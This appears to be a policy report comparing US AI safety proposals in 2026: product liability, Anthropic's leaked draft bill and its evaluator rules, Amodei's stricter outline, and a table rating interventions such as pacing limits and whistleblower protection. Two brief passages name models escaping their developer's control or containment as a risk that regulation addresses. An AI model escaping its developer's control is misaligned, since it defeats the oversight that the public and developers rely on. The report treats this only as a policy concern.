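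Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". New EU rules on strict product liability take effect on 9 December. Liability gives every lab, whatever its size, a reason to prevent ordinary harm. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

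### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Sacks thought it covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it did too little to control them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

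Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Under the draft, the court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This would reduce the chance of a mistaken order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June, but it would also make a justified order slower and harder to get.

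The draft required labs to use independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the government. But evaluators could certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower protections survived. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. However, Hashim considers its provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

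Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put the June framework into legal language and left out newer ideas such as pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, it is telling lawmakers what it is asking for.

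Amodei's outline, published six weeks after the leak, is stricter:

| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Who can block a model? | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
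| Is there a speed limit? | No general rule on pacing | A possible waiting period, and limits on progress across the industry |

The outline is an essay, so lawmakers can't vote on it until someone turns it into a bill. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto new regulation, so supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

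### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ in how they affect care in development, protection from theft, detection of errors and accountability. The ratings below are judgements, and the details of any law could change them.

| Proposal | Care in development | Protection from theft | Detection of errors | Accountability | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging some labs | Helps in some conditions | Mixed | Harms | Harms | Leading American labs still separate |
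| Single national project | Less racing at home, perhaps more with China | Mixed | Harms | Harms most | Proposal |
| International laboratory | Less racing between members | Mixed | Mixed | Better than one state's project | Research proposal |
| More public experts and computing | Little direct effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Small programmes and proposals |
| Open public model such as Apertus | Little effect | Little effect | Helps with training methods | Helps slightly | Released |
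| Cautious public lab at the frontier | Helps if it can compete | Harms slightly | Helps | Helps if it shares findings | Economic model |
| New public-interest institutions | Little direct effect | Harms slightly | Helps | Helps | Proposal |
| Evaluators required by law | Helps indirectly | Harms slightly | Helps | Helps | Bill before Congress |
| Protection for outside testers | Little direct effect | Little effect | Helps with released models | Helps | Mostly up to each company |
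| Whistleblower protection | Helps indirectly | Little effect | Helps | Helps | In force in California for some staff |
| Limits on speed | Helps most | Gives time to improve security | Gives time for tests | Depends on the regulator | Outline, with voluntary steps by Anthropic |
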